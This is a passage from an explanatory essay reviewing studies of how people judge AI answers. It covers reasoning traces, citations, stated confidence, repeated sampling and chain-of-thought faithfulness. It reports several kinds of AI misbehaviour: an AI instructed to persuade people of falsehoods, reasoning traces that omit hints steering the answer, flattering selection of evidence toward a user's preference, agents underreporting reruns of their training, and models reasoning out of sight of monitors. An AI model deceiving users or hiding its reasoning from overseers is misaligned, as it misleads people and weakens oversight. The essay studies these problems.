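False trust depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If R1 had got 90% of the problems right and readers had still accepted the same shares of its right and wrong answers, false trust in the group that saw only answers would have been about 9% instead of 47%, while the false acceptance rate would have stayed at 53%. Low false trust may therefore show only that the AI is usually right, even if readers miss most of its errors.

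In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", because these make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures don't support this for traces. Readers who saw the trace accepted 76% of the right answers, up from 61%, but accepted only slightly more of the wrong ones. (In a direct count they also give, readers accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without the trace.) A reader's acceptance of an answer had a likelihood ratio of about 1.15 (0.61 ÷ 0.53) with the answer alone, and about 1.4 with either the trace or arguments for and against. The trace group and the group that saw arguments for and against each judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group. False trust was highest in the answer-only group, although Palod and colleagues say in their introduction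 that traces increased it.

One-sided arguments come closer to the abstract's description, since they produced the highest acceptance of wrong answers. But even they raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

The differences between groups on wrong answers are too small to support firm conclusions. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of around seven percentage points, and the drop from 53% to 47% with arguments for and against could easily be due to chance. The trace's 15-point effect on right answers is harder to attribute to chance. Asking an AI to argue against its own answer is still sensible because it gives the reader something specific to check, but this experiment is weak evidence that it helps people catch mistakes.

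Readers were poor judges of an explanation's value. They rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written those arguments afterwards. The arguments received 83% favourable ratings, against 56.5% for the full traces. When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't.

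Developers of AI systems often test explanations by asking users what they think of them. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a format that splits an AI's reasoning into self-contained steps and lets the reader click on a step to see which earlier ones it depends on. People rated this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary traces. The format should make checking easier, but the ratings don't measure whether readers find more errors.

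### Explanations and sources for factual answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on recall questions. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could follow the links but not search the web.

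| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the top row because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong by themselves. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to factual questions in general, but the comparisons between rows are still informative. An explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

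Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

The links in this experiment led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so a citation that doesn't support its claim could do harm, as when ChatGPT wrongly attributed a theorem to Guth. Sources are less useful for a derivation, because readers can use them to check its premises but usually not the steps specific to the problem.

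Checking a premise is sometimes enough to catch a wrong answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from each square to the next. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted the answer at first, but noticed the mistake after checking sources.

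The larger experiment also indirectly tests Nguyen's hypothesis that a feeling of understanding ends inquiry. When participants saw a wrong answer without an explanation, they wrote a further question they would like to ask in 65% of cases. With an explanation, they did so in only 28% of cases, about the same as for right answers with explanations. The test is indirect because the experiment varied whether people saw an explanation, not how clear it was. But the results suggest that people stop asking questions about as readily after an explanation of a false answer as after an explanation of a true one.

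### Which flaws readers notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asked people to evaluate an AI's argument, whereas the experiments above asked them to judge whether an answer was right. Each of the 800 online workers saw one item: a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether someone's conduct was acceptable. Some of the arguments were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

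Readers flagged an error in 39% of the arguments with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invention. They also flagged an error in 15.5% of the sound arguments, so some of the apparent detections were probably lucky guesses or unrelated complaints.

These rates show how much a reader can conclude from finding no flaw in an argument. Suppose four in five arguments are sound and the rest all contain the same kind of flaw.

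| Flaw in the other arguments | Share sound if the reader flags nothing | Share sound if the reader flags an error |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 85% | 61% |
| Contradiction | 92% | 47% |
| Invention | 91% | 48% |

When the possible flaw is an omission, reading an argument and finding no fault raises the chance that it is sound only from 80% to 85%. A reader who does flag an error is probably wrong. A missing step, like the unstated assumption in the two-test problem, leaves nothing in the text for the reader to notice. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common of the three flaws in unaltered reasoning from six models.

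People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound argument, with average ratings of 3.1 and 3.2 out of 7. Those who flagged the flaw gave an average of 2.0. People who already distrust a system may look harder for flaws, so the lower rating doesn't prove that noticing a flaw lowers trust.

Moral arguments are also an unusual test, because people often disagree about the verdict and some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to state. But the researchers explicitly asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error. Chatbot users aren't normally asked this, so they may notice even fewer errors.

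Contradictions were the easiest flaw to notice, but people who notice one don't always reject the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one, so most readers either overlooked the contradictions or accepted the answers anyway.

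Park and colleagues also hedged some arguments with words such as "might" and "perhaps", and made others sound confident with words such as "clearly" and "definitely". Participants flagged errors in 50% of the hedged arguments, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. These averages are too low to cover only flawed arguments, so they must include sound ones, and part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for omissions, where the text gives readers the least evidence of an error.

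The confident wording didn't change how far people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Steyvers and colleagues found a strong effect, but the answers in their study included explicit statements of confidence. Readers evidently use such statements to estimate the chance that an answer is right. Words like "clearly", scattered through an argument, seem to make readers less likely to look for faults.

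### Conversation and feedback

Chatbot users can also argue with the system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such conversations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. Its success therefore shows how far a capable system can mislead people when instructed to. An AI that is wrong by mistake may be less persuasive.

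In one experiment, 128 students received no feedback on their answers. For some of them, the AI argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with them about a question they had been very unsure of, and 89% adopted its answer. When the AI had been right in the first four conversations, 90% did. In another experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 61% adopted the AI's answer if it had been wrong in the first four, compared with 95% if it had been right.

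Feedback made an even larger difference when people already knew the answer. In an experiment with 420 students, each student's last question was one they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

| | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Without feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

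The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. In the top row, people used a track record as reductionists recommend. It is reasonable to trust an adviser more after four correct answers, but that is a very short record, and the added trust makes people easier to mislead when the adviser is wrong.

A one-line hint naming the AI's answer persuaded 17% of the students who saw it instead of having a conversation, while conversations with the AI persuaded 42%. The answer was always wrong, so the difference must come from what the AI said to defend it and how it said it.

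The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. In the final conversation, GPT-5 won people over 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time. The likelihood ratio of being persuaded was therefore about 2 for a human adviser and about 1.2 for GPT-5. This is what one would expect if AI has broken the signal that Tao describes, though the difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant. Human advisers succeeded only 26% of the time when they had to defend a false answer after choosing the true one themselves.

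People can also accept wrong answers they could easily check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people adapted versions of problems like the bat-and-ball problem, and access to an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, in one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the AI followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Answers to these problems usually take seconds to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, which is 10 cents too much.

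PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers when they could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether they were right, compared with 20% without the bonus and feedback. Participants received the two together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people followed the AI more readily if they trusted AI more, found thinking less enjoyable, or scored lower on a test of reasoning ability.

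### Recall compared with reasoning

None of these researchers designed an experiment to compare how well the same readers judge answers to recall questions and to reasoning-heavy ones. The experiments therefore don't directly show that polished prose misleads people more about reasoning, although the loss of good writing as a signal of good reasoning would suggest that it does.

Steyvers and colleagues offer the closest comparison between recall and reasoning questions. Their readers were about equally bad at judging trivia answers and exam answers, but the two sets of answers came from different models, and many of the exam questions also test recall. The false acceptance rates of 83% for explained factual answers and 58% for one-sided arguments about exam problems aren't comparable either, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose facts that people tend to get wrong.

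People also accept too many AI answers on recall questions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers either chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong or showed participants wrong answers prepared in advance, so relying on the AI was a mistake.

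In one of the five experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, people without the AI were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, while people with it were right 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76. When people with the AI earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted it a little less often and were right 17% of the time, but they still declined to answer only 2% of the questions.

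These questions involved almost no reasoning for the AI to present persuasively. Having an answer available seems to discourage people from admitting that they don't know. A fair test of the effect of wording would give the same readers polished and plain versions of the same answers, with equal error rates for recall and reasoning questions. It would then compare how much polish changes the false acceptance rate for each type of question.

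### Whether knowing the subject protects readers

The expert referees in the First Proof project found subtle flaws, but they had plenty of time and a duty to look for them. None of the experiments described here gave the same AI arguments to specialists and to lay readers, so the effects of expertise and effort are hard to separate.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students resisted falsehoods more when they felt sure of their own answer. In first conversations about questions they felt sure of, an AI that disagreed with them changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure of, it was about equally persuasive either way. This suggests that people may judge an argument better when they already know something to compare it with, although feeling sure isn't the same as being right.

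Palod and colleagues asked readers how well they knew each problem. On problems that readers said they couldn't solve, they correctly judged 47% of bare answers, 57% of answers with arguments for and against, and 59% of answers with the full trace. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped somewhat, even when readers couldn't have produced it themselves. On problems that readers said they could solve at once, they correctly judged 80% of bare answers and 64% of answers with a trace. These smaller comparisons are even less certain than the overall ones, and readers who claimed to know the answer weren't necessarily experts.

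People who think they know a topic well may not be much better at judging an AI on it. Steyvers and colleagues compared readers who expected to answer more than half of the questions on a topic correctly with readers who expected to do worse, and found no clear difference in how well the two groups judged the AI.

### How the results might change in ordinary use

The high error rates in these experiments make it easier to measure what people miss, but the best current models make fewer errors on well-specified problems. Suppose an AI gets 95% of its answers right, and its readers accept 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, as the people who saw the trace did. Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept 722 of the 950 right ones and reject about 22 of the 50 wrong ones. They would judge about 74% of the answers correctly, compared with 95% for a reader who accepted everything. Most of the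 answers they rejected would be right, and they would still accept about 28 wrong ones.

Real users would probably accept more answers from such a system than the readers in the experiment did. They would accept more right answers, but their false acceptance rate could also rise, since the students became easier to mislead after four good answers. Someone who has seen hundreds may hardly check at all.

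Some differences between these studies and real use should make real users more careful than the participants. Most participants were students or online workers with little at stake, and the instructions usually stopped them from looking things up. A patient deciding about treatment has a stronger reason to check than a participant earning 25 cents, and can ask a doctor. But the participants also had reasons to be careful, since they knew they were in a study and the instructions for several tasks told them to look for errors.

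These studies also used older models. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for the exam questions, and the newest model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5, is well behind the systems of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and probably fewer of the plain contradictions that readers catch most easily. If the remaining mistakes are mainly missing steps and unstated assumptions, readers may catch a smaller share of them.

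Exposure was brief in every case. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues spent about a minute on each factual question, and the workers recruited by Park and colleagues saw a single argument. Someone who uses the same system for months has far more chances to learn where it fails, but they can learn this only if they find out when it was wrong, which is often difficult with questions that need a lot of reasoning.

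## What an AI's confidence, consistency and shown reasoning reveal

People who seldom find out when an AI was wrong can still ask it how sure it is, ask the same question again, or read the reasoning it shows. These checks take little effort, but they all rely on the system that produced the answer, so a flaw in that system can affect both the answer and the check.

### Asking for a number

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't see those probabilities, but they can ask the model how confident it is. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) told models to work out an answer, reason about how likely it was to be right, and then pick one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). The model generates this confidence level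 token by token, like the rest of its answer, so it can be wrong too. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epistemic Alignment* that chat interfaces have no structured way to request suitable expressions of uncertainty. Users therefore have to think of asking for a confidence level, and most never see one.

Researchers often grade stated confidence with the Brier score. If p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

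**Brier score = average of (p − y)²**

Lower Brier scores are better, and 0 is perfect. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. Exaggerating confidence worsens the average score. If answers of some kind are right 60% of the time, stating 60% confidence scores 0.24 on average, while stating 90% scores 0.33.

Three imaginary systems show what the score responds to. Each gets 60 of 100 answers right.

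| Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0.24 |
| 90% on half of the answers (45 of 50 right), 30% on the other half (15 of 50 right) | 0.15 |
| 95% on every answer | 0.36 |

The system that varies its confidence is far more useful than the one that always states 60%, though the two are equally well calibrated. It states 90% for three quarters of its right answers and one eighth of its wrong ones, so a stated 90% has a likelihood ratio of 6.

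Because the Brier score mixes accuracy, calibration and discrimination, researchers usually report two other measures with it. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The system that varies its confidence scores 81% on discrimination.

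### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Yoon and colleagues compared six models that write long reasoning traces with versions that don't, on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. The published figures for two of the six reasoning models are identical in every column, so the evidence may cover only five. All the models were fairly small ones that anyone can download.

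On trivia questions, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 gave a confidence of 85% or 95% for more than four fifths of its answers, although only 72% were right. A reasoning model built on the same base used a wider range of confidence levels, and its calibration error was 4 percentage points instead of 13. It was therefore much less overconfident on average, but its confidence was barely better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination rising only from 77% to 78%.

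Discrimination also varied a great deal with the questions. These are the ranges for the six reasoning models.

| Questions | Right answer gets higher confidence |
|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 76–81% |
| Short factual questions (NonambigQA) | 72–76% |
| Multiple-choice exam, mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | 78–87% |
| Multiple-choice exam, other subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 65–69% |
| Graduate-level, mathematics (SuperGPQA) | 63–68% |
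| Graduate-level, other subjects (SuperGPQA) | 54–59% |

On the hardest questions outside mathematics, where readers would most like a warning, the models' confidence was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the signal may also come from the test's multiple-choice format. When an ordinary model worked out an answer that wasn't among the options, it tended to pick the nearest one and lower its confidence from 95% to 85%. Open questions to a chatbot have no options, so the model doesn't get this clue that its working has gone wrong.

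To find out where the improvement came from, Yoon and colleagues cut the traces short at regular intervals and asked each time for an answer and a confidence level. In one case the answer stayed "Cleisthenes", but the stated confidence fell when Pericles came up in the trace as an alternative and rose again after he was ruled out. Across many questions, the reasoning models' confidence became more accurate as the trace went on, while ordinary models showed no such trend. Removing the alternatives and second thoughts from one model's traces raised its calibration error on the trivia questions from 4 points to 16. Removing the passage about the model's own confidence made little difference.

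A model's confidence seems to depend on whether it comes across something that counts against its answer. Forcing a model to reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of its reasoning trace didn't reliably help.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later ran a similar test on larger models, giving 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, imagined physical scenes, exact words in well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, scored 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and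 a minute per question, scored 0.105.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence did help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The model was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% confidence for every answer would have earned a worse score, 0.143. Some of these distinctions were easy to make, however, because the test mixes calculations with questions that nobody could answer by reasoning. Nearly all the models had well-calibrated confidence on the mathematics, which was easy for most of them.

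*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely than other models' did. It also found that overconfidence grew as tasks became harder, and that models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning. A model whose stated confidence is more accurate can still answer too often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training for reasoning can make models worse at holding back on unanswerable questions.

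Developers can train models to give better confidence numbers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training changed a model from "confidently wrong" to "uncertain when wrong" without harming its reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. Users can't tell from the number whether their chatbot was trained this way.

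### Confidence before and after an attempt

The probability that a model can solve a question is different from the probability that a particular answer it gives is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the model's confidence before reasoning as an estimate of the first and its confidence after reasoning as an estimate of the second.

An AI's advance estimates of whether it can solve a problem can be very poor. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave each a probability and then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false statement, which left 87. The stated probabilities for these averaged 62%, which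 implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that giving every problem 50% would have scored. But a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one 71% of the time. The model gave 75% or more to four of the nine problems it solved and to 13 of the 78 it didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A mathematician could sensibly use the estimates to choose which problems to try first, but would be badly misled by taking them literally.

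The way the researchers chose the problems probably makes the overconfidence look worse, because a list of problems that a model rates highly will include many that it has overrated. But Khaitan and colleagues also found a more specific cause. The model repeatedly treated a plausible way of reducing a conjecture to a simpler statement as nearly a proof. On the problem it rated at 90%, the work ended in a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. The estimates left out the difficulty of the hard step, which is also where the First Proof referees found the written arguments thinnest.

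### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests developers use encourage models to answer when they should say "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than not answering.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each answer 70 correctly and have a one-in-five chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 30. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets six right and scores 76. A leaderboard that ranks models by score would put the second model first, although it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

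Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details. Language models grade several of the benchmarks, so a plausible bluff sometimes counts as correct.

They propose that test instructions should state a confidence target, t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" nothing, and a wrong answer would cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

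**p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) > 0**

which holds exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.) The honest model still scores 70, while the guesser drops to 76 − 24 × 3 = 4. This is the rule for relying on an answer when a mistake costs three times what a right answer gains, so the test would reward models for declining exactly where such a user would want them to.

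Models still have an incentive to guess when they can search the web, because the marking rewards a guess whenever the search fails. Training on human feedback can also encourage guessing, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from test scores. But their account fits the evidence that training can draw better confidence reports from a model without improving its answers. It implies that when a system gives an answer instead of "I don't know", this is weak evidence that it had good grounds for the answer.

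### Asking the same question ten times

Users can look for signs of uncertainty without relying on the AI's own report, by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, so its answer may change each time. Most of the answers will agree if training has given it a firm answer, but they will tend to vary if it is guessing.

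Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned one can't work it out from the others. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

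Comparing answers is easy for dates, but longer answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that deals with this, called semantic entropy. A computer collects several answers to a question, and a language model sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

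**H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

It is zero when all the answers mean the same, and it grows as they spread over more groups.

The next table applies this to ten invented answers to each of three questions. In the medical question, the laboratory ran both tests on the same blood sample, and whenever one test is wrong the other is too, so the patient's chance of being ill is 8%.

| | Melting point of gallium | Birthday of an obscure person | Chance of illness after two positive tests |
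|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | 29.8 °C (ten times) | 3 March (twice), 15 June (twice), six other dates (once each) | "45%", "0.45" or "nine in twenty" (nine times), 8% (once) |
| Groups | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Entropy | 0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Most common answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The scattered dates are a clear sign that the AI may be wrong. But the answers to the medical question agree almost as closely as those about the melting point, so a reader who goes by the majority will dismiss the one correct answer.

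The error recurs because repeated attempts differ only where the model has more than one likely output. If its training strongly favours multiplying the two tests' error rates as though the errors were independent, nearly every attempt will multiply them, however it is worded. A thousand attempts would only give a more precise estimate of how often this happens. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch arbitrary errors and said that it doesn't cover systematic failures of reasoning.

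Kalai and colleagues give a real case that comes close. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. Its answers suggest slight uncertainty between 2 and 3 and give no sign that both are wrong. Newer models that reason at length count letters correctly, but the same pattern can recur wherever a model applies the wrong method.

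How strongly agreement between repeated attempts supports an answer therefore depends on which kind of error a system tends to make. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Call an answer stable if at least eight of ten attempts give it, and suppose that 95% of correct answers, 2% of arbitrary errors and 90% of errors of method are stable.

| The 20 wrong answers | Stable and right | Stable and wrong | Chance that a stable answer is right |
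|---|---|---|---|
| All arbitrary | 76 | 0.4 | 99% |
| Half arbitrary, half method | 76 | 9.2 | 89% |
| All method | 76 | 18 | 81% |

If all the AI's errors are arbitrary, ten attempts at a question are nearly enough to show whether its answer is right, but if they are all errors of method, getting the same answer each time raises the reader's confidence by only one percentage point.

The division between recall and reasoning doesn't match these types of error exactly. A model may make the same recall error every time when it repeats a popular misconception, because so many of its training texts contain it, and an arithmetic slip in a long derivation may well change from one attempt to the next. But repeating a question still protects a reader better on obscure facts than on problems like the two tests, because guessed facts tend to vary between answers and an unstated assumption tends to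 recur.

A model's stated confidence is unlikely to reveal that it has overlooked a possibility. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, confidence fell when the reasoning trace included an alternative. A model that never considers whether the two tests could fail for the same reason will therefore probably state high confidence every time. A reader who treats that confidence and ten matching answers as separate evidence is largely counting the same thing twice.

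Repeating a question is also uninformative if the system has no randomness in it. Developers can set a model to choose the most probable token each time, as Yoon and colleagues did so that others could reproduce their results, and it will then give much the same answer however uncertain it was. Repeating the question within one conversation is a poor test for a different reason, because the earlier answer is part of the text that the model continues. A new conversation avoids this. Rewording the question helps a little more, since it can change an answer that depended on a phrase, but it won't expose an assumption that the model makes under every wording. Comparing models from different companies won't expose the assumption either if they share it.

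### Planting a hint

A reasoning trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is one, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. When the hint changes the model's answer to C, it must have had an influence, so they check whether the trace mentions it, as a faithful trace would.

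Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, against 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Later that year, Anthropic researchers reported lower rates in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They used six kinds of hint and found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these studies. Training the models to reach correct answers raised the rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

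R1's two figures differ partly because the hints were different. *Lie to Me* also describes a test with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model's rate of faithfulness, like its accuracy, varies with what it is tested on.

These rates limit what a reader can learn from a trace that mentions no outside influence. Suppose that something in the user's message, perhaps the answer they were hoping for, determines 20% of a system's answers, and that the traces mention this influence in 39% of those cases and never mention it falsely. Of 100 answers, the influence determines 20, and the traces for 12.2 of those don't mention it. The traces for the other 80 don't mention it either. If a trace doesn't mention the influence, the chance that it determined the answer is therefore 12.2 in 92.2, or about 13%, compared with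 20% before reading the trace.

The test covers only influences that researchers thought to plant, and a hint lets the model answer without much reasoning. But on a problem that takes many dependent steps, the model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives this as a reason to expect traces to be informative on hard tasks, but warns that this property may be fragile.

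OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that reasoning traces will become harder to rely on for monitoring as models grow more capable. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far models can control what their traces contain. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins. Models that predict text better also reason better without a written trace, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give models more control over their traces.

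Safety researchers already thought that a released product, OpenAI's Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. It based this on tests that the institute, a British government body, runs on models before their release.

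Developers may be able to slow or reverse this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its output. In three test models, it partly restored the trace's informativeness that other training had reduced. It also made traces more relevant to the final answer in models that had not been degraded. The reward depends on how well the trace predicts the answer, whether or not the answer is right, so a trace that plainly treats the two tests as independent would score well if the model then answers 45%.

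Most of this research aims to catch AI agents that misbehave, whereas a person with a question wants to know whether to trust the answer. If a model does half of its reasoning without writing it down, its answer may be just as reliable, and its track record will show whether it is. But the reader can't check the steps it didn't write down, and an interface that shows only a summary of the written reasoning can leave out more.

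### When an unfaithful trace is good enough

An argument can be sound even if the system didn't use it to reach its answer. Suppose a student mentions that the textbook gives 45% for the problem about two tests, and that the problem describes the tests as independent. The AI takes the figure from the student's message, then writes a derivation of 45% that never mentions the textbook. The trace is unfaithful, but a reader who knows some probability can check every step and confirm that the answer follows. Similarly, mathematicians often guess a result by analogy before they prove it, and the proof is still valid.

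A faithful trace can also record bad reasoning. If a model gets an answer of 99% by mistakenly multiplying the two error rates, and writes down every step, the trace is faithful but the answer is wrong.

The faithfulness of an AI's shown reasoning therefore matters less to readers who can check the argument than to those who can't. Readers who can check it can judge whether the conclusion follows without knowing how the AI reached it. Other readers can use the argument only as evidence of the process behind the answer, and unfaithful reasoning is weak evidence of that. Even faithful reasoning helps them only if they can recognise a good process.

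Checking the steps is not enough when an argument depends on weighing evidence rather than proving something. A user might ask which of two business plans is better and reveal a preference for the cheaper one. A system that favours the cheaper plan for that reason could list five real advantages and leave out the two considerations that should have decided the matter. Its conclusion would be biased even though each statement was correct. A proof either establishes its result or doesn't, whatever the writer's reasons for choosing the steps. But when an argument rests on a selection of evidence, the reader also needs to know how the system made the selection. This also applies to reports of completed work. For example, the agents that Epoch AI tested reran their training and barely mentioned it.

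The user with the two plans can run a small version of the researchers' experiment by describing the plans in a new conversation without revealing a preference, then again with the opposite preference. If the recommendation follows the stated preference each time, that preference is determining the answer, whatever reasons appear in the trace. If the recommendation stays the same, the user can largely rule out flattery, but all three answers could still share a mistaken assumption.

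## Checks that do not rely on the AI's word

A reader can avoid depending on an AI's word by testing its answer against something outside the AI, rather than asking it again or reading the reasoning it shows. The strictest test requires the AI to write its argument in a language that an ordinary computer program can check step by step.

### How a proof checker works

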